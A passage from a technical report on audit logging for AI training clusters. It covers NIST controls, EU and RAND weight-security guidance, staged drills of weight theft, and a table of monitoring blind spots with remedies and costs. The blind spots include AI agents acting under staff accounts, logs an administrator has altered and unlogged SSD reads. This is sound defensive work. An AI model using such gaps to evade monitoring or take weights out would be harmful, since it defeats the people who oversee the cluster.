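| AC-6(9) | Logs of privileged functions | Weigh the risk carefully before cutting them | Run a sudo command on each kind of server and find it in the SIEM |
| AU-2 | Choice of events | Remove duplicates, and cut more only if the risk is tolerable | Confirm that a merged line still lists every node |
| AU-3 | Content of records | More detail in higher-priority zones | Find the user, job, file and client address in one changelog entry |
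| AU-4 | Storage capacity | Adjust logging by zone, and allow for growth when buying equipment | Compare a week's real volume with the planned 4.4 TB a day |
| AU-5 | Failure of logging | Early alerts and a fast response, above all for diskless nodes | Stop a collector and time the alert |
| AU-11 | Retention | Different periods for records of different sensitivity and use | Retrieve a login record from the oldest month |

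Guo and colleagues' draft overlay adds no HPC advice to the controls for timestamps (AU-8) or for protecting logs (AU-9), so NIST's general text applies unchanged. That text gives little guidance for a cluster, where a thousand clocks can show different times and one root password may give access to every server. The overlay leaves out AU-14, the control for session recording, so a site that wants recordings has to add that control.

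The example case offers a test of the draft's logging priorities, which put data storage and computing last:

| Zone | Records per day | What they show in the example case |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.4 GB of accounting and session recordings | Account, job and node |
| Access | About 1 GB of logins and outside flows | The login from the VPN address, and 2 TB leaving |
| Data storage | About 1 GB of file opens and byte totals | The 400 weight files and the bytes read |
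| Computing | 12 GB of process starts, 7 GB of GPU metrics, 4.4 TB of system logs | The transfer program and the idle GPUs |

Without logs from the last two zones, the team would know that res117's job ran when 2 TB left the cluster, but it couldn't show that the data was the model. The storage records that show this amount to one gigabyte a day. The computing zone's records of process starts are nearly as valuable, and only its system logs are expensive. Ranking logs by type of record therefore suits a training cluster better than ranking them by zone.

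The management zone should still rank first, because whoever controls it can undermine the other records. But the draft's ranking is based on CISA's guide to M-21-31, which OMB rescinded 18 days after the final overlay came out. Any site that still follows the ranking should be able to justify it without relying on that guide.

In a newer NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (July 2026) call for automated, real-time logging "at every data touchpoint" and describe logging at data transfer nodes as essential. They also want custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Taken literally, this would include logging every read of training data, which takes far more resources than logging reads of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centers still lack established security standards, and their draft is a threat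 analysis without detailed controls.

### Contractors, European rules and RAND's levels

Three other documents matter to companies that M-26-14 doesn't bind.

NIST SP 800-171 applies through contracts to private companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. It requires records that identify individual users, an alert when logging fails, synchronized clocks and protection of the logs, but sets no fixed retention period. The shared "pretrain" login would be a problem under the first requirement unless the login node's records show which engineer switched to it.

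The security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, covers the most capable models. Signatories commit to keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and to raising alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. For the example cluster, the register would have to include the replica in the object store, the backups and the copies on nodes' SSDs, which are easy to forget.

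In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for model weights based on which attackers a developer wants to withstand, from amateurs to the most capable state operations. Its most useful recommendation for logging is to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, which leaves the team with fewer logs to watch.

### Replaying the example case

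CISA's architecture includes a checklist for judging whether a logging plan works in practice. According to Help Net Security, it covers whether the data is timely and detailed enough and whether an agency would notice if its logging degraded. The best way to check this is to stage an event that the logs are meant to capture.

A tester fills 400 files of 5 GB each with random numbers and puts them in a folder with the same permissions and logging as the real weights. The team adds the folder to its list of checkpoints so that the whole-model test applies to it. One night, the tester submits a job that reads the files and sends them to a company-owned server outside the cluster. Only a duty manager knows about the exercise. The job uses one node for 35 minutes, which costs about $9 in GPU time at $2 per GPU-hour.

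The next morning, an analyst gets only the date and has to find out who ran what, who read the files, whether an administrator was involved, what left the cluster and in what order. The tester compares the answers with notes made during the job and marks each expected record as found, late, wrong or missing. Wrong records deserve the most attention because an analyst would have relied on them.

Replaying stored logs takes less work than a full test. The team changes the dates on records from an earlier test and feeds them into the SIEM after every update to its rules. This shows whether the alerts still fire, but it doesn't test the collectors, clocks or storage servers, so it can't replace the full test.

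### Switching off a log source

The heartbeat and silence queries should catch a dead source, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. To test this, the team stops one source on one machine without telling the analysts and measures how long it takes before someone asks about it. If the stopped source is Slurm's accounting, the changelog or the flow records on the external line, a second record needs to run during the test, because a real theft could happen while the source is off.

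Testing one source a week would take 125 years on 1,084 machines with about six sources each. Testing one machine for each kind of source is enough to check the alert rule, and at that rate a dozen kinds take three months. Machines added later need a separate check against the inventory.

Some logging failures occur while records keep arriving and the heartbeat looks healthy. Barmettler mentions missing fields and "parsers drift", meaning that the software that splits log lines into fields no longer matches their format. After a Slurm update, for example, the user name might land in the wrong column, and every query by user would return nothing. An hourly test job with known values in each field catches this if a script compares the stored record with the expected one.

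### Timing the human decision

The copy ends 25 minutes after the alert on outside traffic. The table assumes that an analyst needs 20 of those minutes to wake up, check the job and cut the connection, and data keeps leaving during that time.

| | Full 10 Gbit/s line | 1 Gbit/s cap per node |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, after the transfer starts | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Connection cut | 22 minutes | 34 minutes |
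| Data already gone | 1.6 TB, or 82% of the model | 0.26 TB, or 13% |

A drill should therefore record how much data would have left, as well as whether the analyst met the deadline. Some drills should run at night and on weekends, since much of the Hugging Face intrusion happened on a weekend. Each drill should record four times: when the event happened, when the alert fired, when someone opened the alert, and when someone decided what to do. A long gap between the last two often means that the analyst had no authority to cut off a node and was looking for someone who did. Giving analysts written permission in advance is an easy way to avoid that delay.

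One successful drill proves little. On-call staff who miss the deadline one night in ten would still have a 28 percent chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row.

### Blind spots, remedies and costs

The table lists the main blind spots from earlier sections. Costs are for the example cluster, and the volumes are before compression.

| Blind spot | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Job records lost while Slurm's database is down | Alert on the lost connection | One alert rule |
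| Programs that a job script starts | Kernel process events | 3 GB a day |
| The person behind a job on a shared Ray cluster | A separate Ray cluster per job, or personal credentials | Start-up time for each job |
| Files that a job opened on Lustre | Changelog with opens turned on | 47 MB a day, plus load on the metadata servers |
| Weights read from a node's own SSD | Audit rule on the cache folder, which the epilog empties after each job | At least 80 seconds to reload 2 TB |
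| Object-store reads under a shared role | Short-lived credentials for each job | Engineering time |
| Commands typed in a root shell | Session recording at the gateway | 0.3 GB a day, and a loss of privacy for administrators |
| AI agents working under staff accounts | A separate account for each agent | An identity service, and 9 GB of process events a day |
| The person using a valid credential | Device certificates and screen-lock times | Little data, but the doubt never quite goes away |
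| GPU activity in confidential-computing mode | Collector inside the virtual machine, power readings from outside | Changes to the machine image |
| The other end of a transfer over the fabric | Packet samples on RoCE, separate partitions on InfiniBand | Upkeep of the partitions |
| Data leaving the cluster | Flow records for every outside connection | 0.9 GB a day |
| Clocks that have drifted | Offset of every machine, once a minute | 156 MB a day |
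| Log sources that have gone silent | Heartbeat from every machine, once a minute | 312 MB a day |
| Logs that an administrator has altered | Separate accounts for the store, chained hashes sent outside | 46 KB a day, and more accounts to manage |
| Logs that only a cloud provider holds | Contract terms that name each log | Negotiation, possibly a higher price |
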